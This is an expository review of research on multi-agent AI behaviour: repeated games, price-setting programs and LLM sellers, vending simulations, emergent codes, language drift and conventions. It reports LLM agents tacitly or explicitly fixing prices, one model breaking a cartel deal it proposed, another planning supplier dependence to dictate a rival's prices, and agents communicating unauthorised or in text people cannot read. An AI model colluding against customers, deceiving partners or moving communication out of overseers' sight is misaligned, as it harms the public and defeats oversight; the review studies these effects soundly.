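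Most other experiments keep the length of the game fixed. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play 144 kinds of two-player game, always for ten rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 met a player that defected once and then cooperated in every later round. GPT-4 never cooperated with it again, which matches the strategy called grim trigger. But when the researchers told GPT-4 that the other player sometimes made mistakes, it returned to cooperation in the third round. Since the game was still ten rounds long, it is hard to attribute GPT-4's unforgiving play to the game's length.

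Akata and colleagues also tested a game in which both players gain by choosing the same option but prefer different ones. People often solve it by taking turns. GPT-4 failed to coordinate with a partner that was already alternating between the two options, although it did better when the researchers asked it to predict the partner's move before choosing its own. Ten rounds were long enough for both players to benefit from taking turns, but GPT-4 still had to recognise the pattern and act on it.

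*Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) compares single rounds with ten repeated rounds of a game between users, developers and regulators. Repetition changed how GPT-4o played but affected Mistral Large less. Repeated rounds add both a past and a future, so the models may have been reacting to what others had done rather than to the prospect of meeting them again.

### Learning algorithms that raise prices

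Sellers face a similar problem. Each can gain by undercutting the others today, but all earn more if prices stay high. Tacit collusion is coordination against the interests of others, in this case customers, without an explicit agreement.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether simple learning programs would arrive at it on their own. Two programs sold competing products in a simulated market and could choose among 15 prices. Each remembered only the last pair of prices, of which there are 225, and kept a table with an estimated value Q for every price it might choose after each pair, 3,375 entries in all. After each period, the program updated the entry that it had just used by a rule called Q-learning:

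new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit this period + δ × best Q available next)

Here α sets how fast new experience replaces old. The discount factor δ, which was 0.95 in the main experiment, is the value of a unit of profit next period relative to one now. It has the same role as the continuation probability. The programs chose prices at random at first and gradually relied more on their tables.

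Calvano and colleagues measured profit gain, which is 0% if the programs earn what they would in one-off competition and 100% if together they earn as much as a monopolist. Across 10,000 combinations of settings for learning and exploration, the average profit gain was between 70% and 90%. To find out why prices stayed high, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other cut its price in response, and prices usually returned to their earlier level within five to seven periods. This punishment made the original cut unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. The programs never used grim trigger, which punishes a single price cut with low prices forever, probably because one of them would sooner or later have undercut the other while experimenting.

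Calvano and colleagues varied δ, the weight the programs gave to future profits. As they lowered it to 0.35, the profit gain fell from over 80% to 16%, and the spacing of the available prices could by itself produce a gain of up to 12%. Below that level the gain rose slightly again, which they attribute to a side effect of δ on how fast the programs learn. The programs also made only modest gains when they had no memory of past prices and so couldn't punish a price cut. Memory of a single period was enough for collusion, so the programs didn't need a long shared history once they had finished learning.

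The programs needed a very long time to learn. The experiment ran until each program's strategy had stayed the same for 100,000 periods, which took between about 400,000 and several million periods, depending on how much the programs explored. In one typical setting, the average was 850,000. That would take more than 2,300 years at one price change a day, and about 590 days at one a minute. Critics concluded that such programs were unlikely to collude in real markets, where few firms would accept such a long and costly learning period.

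Calvano and colleagues acknowledge that they chose programs that learn slowly, and they leave the time scale open. They also note that prices began to rise much earlier than the point at which the strategies became stable. Since training time changed only as a side effect of the settings, their experiment can't tell us how much collusion a given amount of training produces. It does separate two kinds of length, however. The programs needed long training to discover the strategy, and they needed a high enough δ for the strategy to be worth following. (Long training has produced many other strategies that nobody designed, in games that have nothing to do with prices.)

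Adding sellers reduced the profit gain from 85% with two sellers to 64% with three and 56% with four. One would expect this from a simple model in which n sellers of identical goods share a market equally, and one that undercuts the rest takes the whole market for a round before prices collapse. A seller that keeps to the high price gets 1/n of the profit in every round, so doing so is at least as profitable as undercutting when 1/(n(1 − δ)) ≥ 1, or δ ≥ 1 − 1/n. Two sellers need a δ of at least 0.5, and ten need at least 0.9. Larger groups of agents may find new ideas faster, but they have more difficulty maintaining this kind of cooperation.

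### Language models as sellers

Language models largely avoid the objection about slow learning. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put them in the same kind of market, with a separate model setting the price for each of two firms. Prices rose well above the competitive level within 300 periods. In its summary of this work, *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) explains the difference by noting that a language model has already learned from a large body of text, and a firm can use it without costly training for its particular market.

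The main experiment used GPT-4 in 42 runs. The models could communicate only through their prices, and their instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion. In half the runs the instructions repeated the importance of profit, while in the other half they included a reminder that undercutting a competitor usually sells more. Prices exceeded the competitive level under both versions but were substantially higher under the one that stressed profit.

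A newer model, GPT-5.2, behaved similarly when Fish and colleagues repeated the test in February 2026 with the instructions that stressed profit. The average price was 1.79, between the competitive price of 1.47 and the monopoly price of 1.92. Average profits correspond to a profit gain of about 43% on Calvano's measure, roughly half what the learning programs achieved with two sellers.

No agent in this experiment ran continuously for long, because each price came from a separate call to the model. Each call's only information about the past was a record of the last 100 periods and two files of plans and insights written by the previous call. The instruction to maximise profit in the long run made future periods relevant to each decision. The experiment shows that a series of short-lived calls can behave like a seller with a reputation to protect.

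To test whether the prospect of retaliation kept prices up, Fish and colleagues returned to early points in completed runs and replaced the model's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The next price rose by an average of 0.039, about 5% of the monopoly markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by almost the same amount. They also erased the file of insights each time. That could have affected prices too, but it can't explain why the two kinds of sentence moved them in opposite directions. They made these changes between the second and thirteenth periods, so reasoning about future retaliation was already affecting prices when the sellers had hardly any history.

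Telling the models to prefer earlier profit had no visible effect on prices. In 12 further runs, the instructions said that profit received sooner was always preferable to profit received later. The average price was 1.685, compared with 1.689 under the most similar earlier instructions. This doesn't necessarily contradict the result for the learning programs, whose collusion largely disappeared as δ fell, because the instruction didn't specify how much less a later profit was worth. In Calvano's version of this market, grim trigger can sustain monopoly prices whenever δ is above about 0.4. A seller could prefer earlier profit quite strongly and still have a δ far above that threshold. The models' plans also mentioned price wars more often than before, so the instruction may have drawn their attention to the future.

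Fish and colleagues state that they studied only one time horizon, 300 periods, so their experiments don't test the effect of length. In their auction experiment, two models bid repeatedly for an item that was worth the same to both. When the instructions stressed that lower bids mean lower payments, the models often bid well below the item's value and made an average profit of 11.5% of that value. When the instructions stressed that higher bids win more often, they bid almost the full value and made 0.6%. Both groups played for 300 periods, so the difference came from the wording, which led the models to one of the many outcomes the folk theorem allows.

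### Sellers that can write to each other

In Vending-Bench, a benchmark from the AI testing company Andon Labs, a model runs a simulated vending-machine business. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes runs that last a full simulated year and many millions of tokens. In a competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run rival machines and can message each other. If they use those messages to agree on prices, the collusion is explicit rather than tacit.

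*AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, 2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 competed for a simulated year and could email each other under pseudonyms. They began coordinating prices after learning that their vending machines would compete on a busy street in San Francisco. According to a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026), all three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14.

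In the simple model for n sellers, three sellers need a δ of about 0.67 to keep such an agreement. If they can change prices daily, they pass that threshold unless the market is about to close. Sol still broke the agreement. It may have expected the others to respond slowly, or it may never have intended to comply. The model also leaves out that sellers have limited stock and that some customers won't switch sellers for a small saving. The future was long enough to support a cartel, but no stable cartel formed, and the sellers first moved towards one after news about the competition.

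Another Andon Labs test shows that how agents treat each other depends heavily on the model. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that when Claude Fable 5 competed with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in the Arena, only Fable 5 initiated price collusion. It also formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations. In one case it planned to make a competitor depend on it for wholesale supplies so it could dictate that competitor's prices. Such a lopsided arrangement, like the last one in the table of patterns, would need a long relationship to be worthwhile for both sides.

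None of the accounts of these long simulations compares shorter markets with longer ones. The three models in the Arena faced the same market for the same length of time, so its length can't explain why only Fable 5 proposed to fix prices. The length could still have made the proposal more attractive to Fable 5. To find out, Andon Labs could tell some groups of sellers that their market will close after a week and others that it will stay open for a year, then compare their first-day prices.

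## What emerges when agents learn together over long training?

The pricing programs of Calvano and colleagues trained for hundreds of thousands of periods before settling on a strategy. Each training update slightly changes how a program behaves, whereas a language model in use does not receive such updates.

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and receives a numerical reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent's parameters to make rewarded actions more likely. When several agents learn at once, each is part of the others' environment, so when one improves, it changes which actions earn the others a reward.

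This can make past experience misleading. Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, disabled a standard technique that retrains agents on stored episodes, because the partners in those episodes no longer behaved like the current ones. In competitive games the same instability can help, because an opponent that has just improved presents a new and slightly harder challenge. Researchers call a series of challenges that agents create for each other an autocurriculum. By 2019, programs that trained against themselves had reached superhuman strength at backgammon and Go.

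### Hide-and-seek

The best-known study of unplanned strategies is OpenAI's *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), in which simulated agents played hide-and-seek hundreds of millions of times.

Each game had one to three hiders, one to three seekers, two ramps, three to nine boxes and randomly placed walls. Agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. A game lasted 240 steps, and the seekers couldn't move for the first 96, which gave the hiders time to prepare. After that, hiders scored 1 if their whole team was out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and seekers scored the opposite. Agents lost 10 points for straying too far from the play area and earned none for touching a box or a ramp.

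Six strategies appeared in this order:

| Strategy | What the agents did | Total episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | Hiders fled and seekers pursued them | From early on |
| Fort building | Hiders pushed boxes together or against walls and locked them | About 25 million |
| Ramp use | Seekers moved a ramp to the fort and jumped in | About 100 million |
| Ramp defence | Hiders took the ramps to the edge of the area and locked them there | About 110 million |
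| Box surfing | Seekers used a locked ramp to get on top of a box, then rode the box to the fort | About 380 million |
| Surf defence | Hiders locked all the boxes before building | Some time after box surfing |

The counts are approximate. Baker and colleagues also give 132.3 million episodes for ramp defence with their default model.

The researchers had expected ramp defence to be the last stage, because it seemed to leave the seekers without a tool, so box surfing and the defence against it surprised them. Surfing works because the simulation lets agents move themselves even when they aren't touching the ground, so an agent that stands on a box while gripping it takes the box with it.

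In a variant of the game where the hiders had to protect food, they pushed the seekers into a corner while the seekers still couldn't move, and walled them in with boxes. The researchers had expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food.

These strategies took a great deal of training, and the intervals between them varied widely. Ramp use came 75 million episodes after the first forts, the defence against it 10 million later, and box surfing another 270 million after that. This uneven spacing is consistent with some steps being much harder to discover than others.

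The opponents were also changing. Seekers have little reason to ride a box until the hiders have put the ramps out of use. If the hiders had stopped learning at the fort-building stage, the seekers might have trained for 380 million episodes without riding boxes. This experiment doesn't show how much of the progress came from additional training and how much from better opponents.

Which strategies emerged, and how quickly, also depended on the training setup. With the default batch size (the amount of experience used for one update), the agents reached ramp defence in 34 hours, playing more than a thousand games a second. With batches a quarter or an eighth as large, training never converged. When the researchers removed the walls, only four of the six strategies appeared, and when they also reduced each team to one agent, only two did. In the food game, adjusting the penalty for standing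 near a wall changed the training needed for the trapping strategy fourfold, from 35 billion to 140 billion samples.

One comparison suggests that without competition, even long training did not lead agents to use tools such as boxes much unless a person directed their attention to them. Baker and colleagues trained other agents to seek out unfamiliar situations instead of winning a game, and continued until the agents' behaviour stopped changing. These agents handled the boxes a lot when the researchers defined "unfamiliar" by the boxes' positions, but much less when the definition covered everything an agent could observe.

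Games stayed the same length throughout training, and hiders late in training locked boxes in the same 96 steps that early hiders had spent running away. Long training can therefore produce agents that use an unplanned strategy almost immediately, and limiting how long the agents run wouldn't prevent this. Training also wouldn't keep producing new strategies indefinitely. Baker and colleagues think a seventh strategy is unlikely in this game because its rules allow only a limited range of strategies.

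### How a signal acquires a meaning

The hiders and seekers had no way to send messages. Other researchers gave agents a communication channel but no language. As Foerster and colleagues explain, a message earns a reward only if the receiver already interprets it correctly. If the receiver doesn't, the sender learns to stop sending it, so neither side has a reason to go first.

A small game shows how chance can break the deadlock. A sender sees a lamp that is equally likely to be red or blue and sends the letter X or Y. A receiver sees only the letter and guesses the colour, and both win if the guess is right. The sender has one urn for each colour, each starting with one ball marked X and one marked Y, and chooses the letter by drawing from the urn for the colour of the lamp. The receiver has one urn for each letter, each starting with one red ball and one blue, and chooses a guess by drawing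 from the urn for the letter received. Both put back the ball they drew, and after a win each adds another of the same kind to that urn.

At first the letters mean nothing, and the pair wins half the time. Suppose that the lamp is red, the sender happens to draw X, and the receiver happens to draw red. The next time the lamp is red, the sender has a 2/3 chance of sending X, and the receiver then has a 2/3 chance of guessing red. If the sender sends Y, the receiver still has an even chance. The probability of a win is

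(2/3 × 2/3) + (1/3 × 1/2) = 11/18

or about 61%. For a blue lamp it has fallen to about 42%, because the receiver now tends to take X for red. One win with blue and Y corrects this and brings the chance to 5/9, or 56%, for both colours. If all the wins come from these two pairings, the chance reaches 83% after nine wins with each and 98% after 99.

X now means red in that the sender uses it for red and the receiver acts accordingly. If the first win had paired red with Y, the opposite code would have had the early advantage and would have worked just as well.

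Foerster and colleagues gave their agents a harder version based on a riddle about prisoners. Each day a warden chooses a prisoner at random and takes him to a room with a light switch, which is the prisoners' only way to communicate. The prisoner can see the switch, change it, and announce that everyone has now visited the room. If he makes the announcement, the group wins if he is right and loses if he is wrong.

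With three prisoners and six days, all four versions of the training method found the best strategy within 5,000 episodes. In the solution analysed, the switch served as a counter. After the second day, one position meant one prisoner had visited and the other meant two had. The agents needed no signal for three, because the third prisoner to visit would end the game.

Adding a fourth prisoner made the problem much harder, with 4^88,572 possible strategies for each agent. Agents that learned separately by trial and error did no better than agents that couldn't communicate. The most successful method gave all the agents the same parameters. During training, it also passed error signals back from receiver to sender, which showed the sender how its message should have differed. Separately developed agents that meet after training don't have this help, so the figure of 5,000 episodes is weak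 evidence of how quickly they might invent a code.

### When a code resembles language

A code can work perfectly without having anything like words. In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017) tested this with 64 objects, one for each combination of four colours, four shapes and four styles. One agent saw an object. The other had to find out two of its attributes, such as colour and shape, by exchanging single symbols with the first over two rounds.

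When each agent had 64 symbols, the one that saw the object mostly ignored the other's questions and gave every object its own pair of symbols. This worked almost perfectly in training, but the agents succeeded only 25.6% of the time with objects they hadn't seen before, for which they had no agreed symbols.

The researchers then reduced the vocabulary to three question symbols, one for each attribute, and twelve answer symbols, one for each value. The agents still didn't develop a simple language, even though the vocabulary seemed the right size for one. The answering agent's second symbol meant nothing without its first, and the same symbol could describe different attributes in different tasks.

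Symbols acquired stable meanings only when Kottur and colleagues limited the answering agent to four symbols and erased its memory between rounds. One question symbol was then always a request for the colour, and a particular reply to it always meant blue. Four symbols over two rounds allow only 16 pairs, so the agent could no longer give each of the 64 objects its own pair.

The structure came from the restrictions rather than the length of training. The agents earned near-perfect training rewards in all three settings, so more episodes would have given the first two pairs little reason to abandon codes that already worked.

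Mordatch and Abbeel (2018), in *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations*, also had to encourage structure in their agents' language. The agents moved around a flat world with coloured landmarks, and one might need another to go to a particular landmark but be unable to show it which one. They could use up to 20 symbols. One extra reward favoured symbols that were already common, and another favoured messages that made the sender's goal easy to predict.

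The agents developed separate symbols for actions, landmarks and each other. They usually sent the symbol for "go" first, so that the listener could start moving before it knew the destination. If the world contained only one landmark, they developed no symbol for it. They used many symbols early in training and fewer as the code improved, so measuring the protocol's complexity by its number of symbols would have made it appear to get simpler.

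When Mordatch and Abbeel removed the symbols but let the agents see each other, the agents pointed by looking at a landmark. When agents couldn't see where others were looking, they led the recipient to the destination. If the recipient couldn't see them either, they pushed it there. The agents found another way to coordinate when they lost a channel, at least after retraining.

Such codes transfer poorly. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) observes that training fits them to particular tasks and to agents that learned together. According to *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts* (2025), they often take a lot of experience to establish and break easily. Even when agents succeed, they may not understand a symbol in the same way, and according to *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025), most studies don't check whether they do.

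### Language drift

Agents that start with a human language can also move away from it. In 2017, *Deal or No Deal?*, by Mike Lewis and colleagues at Facebook, described programs that bargained over books, hats and balls. The programs first learned to imitate negotiations between people, then practised with each other for reward. When both programs kept learning during this practice, their language diverged from English. The reward depended on the deal rather than the wording, so garbled sentences did not reduce it if they led to a good deal.

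The researchers wanted agents that could negotiate with people, so they kept one partner's parameters fixed while the other learned. Their paper had already described this solution when press reports that summer claimed that Facebook had shut the agents down in fear of a secret language. Dhruv Batra, who worked on both this project and the one with the 64 objects, publicly rejected the story, pointing out that changing the settings of an experiment is not the same as shutting down an AI.

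Researchers call this change language drift, and it doesn't require a second agent. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, studied models that learned alone from a reward for correct final answers. They define drift as the average, over many prompts, of

Σ P(w) ln(P(w) / π(w))

where P(w) is the probability that people would produce the text w and π(w) is the model's. If people and the model would both write a phrase half the time, it contributes nothing to the sum. If the model's probability falls to 1 in 100, the phrase contributes about 2, and the contribution grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. A reward for the answer alone does nothing to stop this. Training a model to imitate a fixed set of texts does, because the model has to stay close to those texts.

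Sullivan and Koller also prove that any cap on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach. They take this as a sign that models may have to give up readable reasoning to become more capable. But their definition of drift covers answers as well as reasoning, so a model that always answers correctly has drifted infinitely far from people who sometimes make mistakes, even if its English is perfect. The proof therefore doesn't show that capable models must become unreadable, and Sullivan and Koller didn't test how much a realistic cap would lower reward.

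Their experiment is more informative about when drift occurs. They trained each of three small models on school mathematics, five times by reward and five times by imitation, then asked other models to guess each answer from part of the written reasoning. Training by reward made the reasoning harder to follow than imitation did for Llama and Gemma, but made almost no difference for Qwen. Qwen could already solve many of the problems and mainly had to learn to stop after answering, while the others had to learn something new. Reward training alone was therefore not enough to cause noticeable drift.

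Copies of Llama or Gemma from different reward-trained runs also had more trouble reading each other's writing than copies trained by imitation did. Sullivan and Koller conclude that each run had developed its own way of writing. The result could also reflect a general loss of clarity, since muddled reasoning would be hard for any reader.

*Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) lists three ways to limit drift: freezing some of a model's layers, training only a small set of added parameters, and penalising the model for departing from its original behaviour. *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes another, which is to add separate training on meaningful language. However, according to Sullivan and Koller, the developers of DeepSeek-R1-Zero found that penalising the model for mixing English and Chinese in its reasoning made the text more readable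 but reduced performance.

### Language models that learn together

It remains unclear whether training language models together leads them to invent codes, or how much training that would take. Developers now train models this way, rewarding them for how well the group performs. *Maestro* (2025) credits such training with "emergent collaboration patterns", but agents can divide their work in new ways while still discussing it in ordinary English.

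Language models also have less reason to invent a code than the prisoners had. The prisoners had no other way to communicate, so almost any workable signal was an improvement. Language models start with a shared language that already works, so a new code would have to be better than English even while the agents were still learning it. The models may also try few alternatives, since *Maestro* notes that they can produce messages that look different but mean much the same thing.

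Yao, Da and colleagues (2026) find in *LangMARL* that language-model agents struggle to develop coordination strategies on their own. They attribute this to the difficulty of telling which agent's actions led to the group's success or failure. If ten agents share one score, a useful message from one may go unrewarded because another made a mistake. Their system assigns credit to each agent separately, and coordination improves.

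Cost is another obstacle. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that joint training on long tasks is expensive because the agents have to work through them repeatedly. Its system leaves the working models' parameters unchanged and trains a separate agent to redirect them when they stray from the goal. Training on tasks that last days would be the most direct way to combine long runs with long training, but it is also the most expensive.

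OpenAI saw unauthorised communication between agents increase during a training run in 2026. The increase could have come from agents using a channel more often, without any change in their language.

Models can produce a new code much faster if someone asks for one. *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that models developed variants of language suited to their task when explicitly prompted to, and that some of these may be more efficient than ordinary language. Sullivan and Koller describe work by Zhu and colleagues in which prompting alone made models compress text into a form that other models could read but people couldn't. Agents may therefore already be able to communicate in ways people can't read when they first meet, and further training could matter mainly by giving them a reason to do so.

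## Do language-model agents form conventions over repeated rounds?

A language model can change its behaviour during a run even though its parameters stay fixed, which researchers call in-context learning. It chooses each word using probabilities that depend on its context, which is all the text it has been given. As the record of earlier exchanges grows, those probabilities change. An agent that has just read five notes beginning with "DONE" is more likely to begin its own note that way. The tendency disappears if someone deletes the notes and restarts the agent.

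### The naming game

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, tested whether in-context learning is enough for a whole group to agree on a name. Their main experiment used 24 copies of one model and ten letters as possible names. At each step, the program picked two agents at random, and each chose a letter without seeing the other's choice. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they differed. Each agent's prompt contained its last five interactions, including both players' choices and the points. The prompt described a game against one other player and didn't mention a group, so the agents had no incentive to seek wider agreement.

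The researchers plotted the share of interactions that ended in a match over successive population rounds. Groups of Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents had settled on a single letter by round 15, while the older Llama 2 took longer. A later paper by the same team defines a population round as one interaction per agent, so 24 for a group of 24. By that definition, 15 rounds are 360 interactions, and each agent takes part in about 30 of them. The researchers also plotted how often agents used each letter during one run. Several letters were about equally popular at first, and then one quickly took over.

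Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement, and took a similar number of population rounds. Each agent therefore needs about as many interactions in a group of 200 as in a group of 24, although the total is about eight times as large.

### How one letter wins

The researchers also measured how Llama 3.1 chooses between two letters, Q and M. With an empty memory, it chooses M 50.8% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. It repeats its letter at least 99% of the time after one match and switches to its partner's letter at least 95% of the time after one mismatch.

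These two habits alone would never produce agreement. If an agent that chose Q meets one that chose M and each adopts the other's letter, the number of agents favouring each letter stays the same. Agreement requires agents to depart from this pattern, which they often do once they remember more than one interaction.

Suppose agents 1 and 2 clash in the first round while agents 3 and 4 match on M. In the second round, agent 1 meets agent 3, agent 2 meets agent 4, and each agent makes its most likely choice given its memory. The measured probabilities then give the last column.

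| Agent | First round | Second round | Chance of choosing M next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chose Q, partner chose M | Chose M, partner chose M | 100% |
| 2 | Chose M, partner chose Q | Chose Q, partner chose M | 84.8% |
| 3 | Chose M, partner chose M | Chose M, partner chose M | 99.9% |
| 4 | Chose M, partner chose M | Chose M, partner chose Q | 15.9% |

Although the letters mean nothing, an early lead for M tends to last, while an equal lead for Q shrinks. In the example, three of the four agents chose M in each of the first two rounds, and the expected share of M in the third is still 75%. If the two letters are exchanged throughout, agent 2, which has failed once with each letter, chooses Q only 45.1% of the time, and the expected share of Q falls to 62.5%.

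### Preferences that only groups have

Flint Ashery and colleagues use the term "collective bias" for a group's tendency to settle on one convention over another. When the choice was between the letters Q and M, single agents of all four models showed no significant preference before playing. Yet all 40 groups of Llama 3 settled on M, as did all 40 groups of Llama 3.1 and 36 of 40 groups of Llama 2. Of the Claude 3.5 Sonnet groups, 26 of 40 settled on M, which is weak evidence of a bias, since a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time.

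Collective bias suggests that a convention can be emergent even when every group settles on the same one. Every Llama 3.1 group chose M, but an agent's first choice would not have predicted this, because the preference appears only when agents respond to a history of interactions. When Llama 3 could choose from the whole alphabet, all its groups settled on A, but this agreement reflects a preference the model already had, since single agents overwhelmingly chose A before playing.

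The word a group settles on is more predictable in larger groups. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) recorded how four models respond to every possible memory and used these records to simulate groups too large to run directly (*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*). Agents used one of two words in each round. In small groups, whichever word gains an early lead by chance usually wins. Above a certain size, every group that reaches agreement chooses the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Which word a group favours can also depend on its size. A single Llama agent prefers "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tend to settle on "gay".

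Some large groups of Llama agents never settled on a shared word when choosing between certain pairs, such as "old" and "young", although the simulations could run for 1,000 population rounds. More time therefore doesn't guarantee a convention, even in a game that rewards agents for matching.

### How many dissenters it takes

Once a group has agreed on a convention, its agents tend to keep following it. An agent whose last five interactions were all matches on M gets nearly the same prompt in round 100 as in round 20, because older interactions have dropped out of its memory. Undisturbed groups kept their conventions, except that when Flint Ashery and colleagues started Llama 3.1 groups with a consensus on Q, the agents immediately switched to M.

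To see how firmly the other conventions held, they included some committed agents, which always chose the other letter. They plotted how often the group produced that letter over the rounds. The table gives the smallest number of committed agents that overturned each convention.

| Model | Needed to overturn M | Needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 6 of 48 (12.5%) | 1 of 48 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 10 of 24 (42%) | None |
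| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 of 24 (21%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 16 of 24 (67%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

In a similar experiment with people, a committed minority needed to make up about 25% of the group to overturn a convention. The figures for models are less precise than they look, since each rests on ten runs, or three for Llama 3. For every model except Llama 3, the committed agents also had to succeed within 30 population rounds, so a smaller minority might have prevailed in a longer run. A few agents with different instructions, or running a different model that doesn't adapt, could also overturn a convention without anyone planning it.

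### Did the models already know the game?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that the result may not show spontaneous agreement. They object that the simulation's code restricts an agent's options to the last word it matched on, which makes further matches on that word likely. They also suspect that the models' training data described such games and that the models are reproducing the known outcome. To test this, they gave the rules to 14 models, ten times each. Most models recognised a coordination game and identified repeating a successful choice as the best move, though fewer predicted that the whole group would converge.

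Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answer that the narrowing rule is a standard part of the naming game, and that the difficulty is getting different pairs to settle on the same word. If the agents had simply kept the first word that worked, different pairs would have kept different words and the group would never have agreed. When the researchers asked models whether the opponent was one player or a population, every answer was one player. They also point out that a memorised outcome can't easily explain why small minorities overturn conventions, or why Llama 3.1 abandons a consensus on Q.

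The reply is convincing about which letter wins and how the group settles on it. The measured probabilities support it, since a Llama 3.1 agent that has matched once and then failed abandons the successful letter at least 84% of the time. Barrie and Törnberg's objection still limits conclusions about agents outside the laboratory, because the prompt told the agents to earn points and that matching earned them, and most models recognise this kind of situation. The experiment shows that agents can quickly agree on a letter when they are rewarded for agreeing, but not that they would seek agreement without a reward.

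### Describing pictures to a partner

People form conventions without being rewarded for it. In a reference game, a speaker describes one of several pictures so that a partner can pick it out. The first description may be "the one that looks like an amber-orange colored dinosaur", but after a few rounds "the dinosaur" is enough.

Hua and Artzi (2024), in *Talk Less, Interact Better*, tested five models that can read images on this game. Each game used four similar pictures and went through all of them six times. For each repetition, they measured the average length of the descriptions, the rate of new words compared with the previous description of the same picture, and how often the listener chose correctly. People's descriptions became shorter and more consistent over the six repetitions. GPT-4, Gemini and Claude gave longer descriptions as the game went on and kept introducing new words.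 The two weaker models, IDEFICS and LLaVa, mostly repeated their first description of each picture.

GPT-4, Gemini and Claude shortened their messages when told to do so each time, but they still changed the wording. Their descriptions became both short and stable only when they were also told to reuse words from earlier messages. Hua and Artzi suggest that the models have no reason to save effort because they don't perceive communication as taking any. This would also explain the contrast with the naming game, where agents lose points until they match. In the reference game, a long description in ordinary English works from the start, and the speaker isn't penalized for its length.

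Models were better at following a convention than at starting one. When Hua and Artzi gave GPT-4 people's increasingly short descriptions without the earlier exchanges, its accuracy fell from 87.5% in the first repetition to 83.8% in the last. With the earlier exchanges, and the pictures shown once in a fixed order, GPT-4 and Claude reached 100%. They may have done this partly by matching words to picture labels without using the pictures. Either way, an agent that never invents shorthand could still help sustain it once another agent or a person has introduced it.

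### Do newer models shorten their messages?

The evidence from newer models is mixed. In *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026) compared 45 pairs of GPT-5 agents with 42 pairs of people in a game with 20 pieces. The agents gave long descriptions from the first round and didn't shorten them. The GPT-5 pairs averaged about 129 words a round and the human pairs about 21. The agents succeeded in 95% of rounds and the people in almost all.

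GPT-5 agents used much the same words as their partners. To test whether partners had agreed on these words, Wang and colleagues compared them with agents from different pairs that were describing the same piece at a similar point in the game. The agents from different pairs shared as much wording as real partners did, with no statistically detectable difference. Human partners, however, shared more wording than people matched from different pairs, and the gap grew over time. Shared vocabulary alone therefore does not show that agents formed a convention. The same is true of the "DONE" tags, which every agent might have used anyway.

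The GPT-5 pairs also had fewer chances to form conventions than the people. The program ended a session as soon as a speaker revealed a piece's label, so the agents played an average of 20 rounds, compared with 78 for the people. There were 20 pieces, so the agents averaged about one round per piece and the people about four. The comparison doesn't show what GPT-5 would do after describing the same piece ten times.

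*LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026) is more positive, finding in another version of the game that models and people each form conventions, but not "with each other". Differences in the model, the instructions or the number of repetitions could explain the disagreement. Training can also change the result. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025) reports this effect from rewarding both success and short messages, and *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025) reports it from training on human conversations.

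### Passing things on

A convention can also develop across a series of agents that each take part only briefly. *Searching for Structure* (2024) describes two language models that communicated with an invented vocabulary and slowly made it more regular. The researchers then added generations of learners, beginning with random words and teaching each new generation only part of the language. In one resulting vocabulary, nearly all the words for a single object end in "-su", those for two objects in "-pepi" and those for three in "-pitite". A new learner can use these endings for combinations it hasn't seen. The vocabulary was easier to learn than a random one, but it wasn't fully precise, because "wipisu" could mean any of three combinations of shape and colour.

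Strategies can also pass between generations of agents. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) give each agent 10 units of a resource and pair the agents at random. One agent decides how much to give away, and the other receives double that amount. After the last round, the higher-scoring half survives, and new agents receive strategies from the previous generation. All the agents would be richer if everyone gave generously, but an agent that receives and never gives will outscore its generous partners. More generations could therefore spread selfishness as easily as cooperation. Donors see information about the recipient's reputation, so they can prevent this by refusing to give to agents with a bad record.

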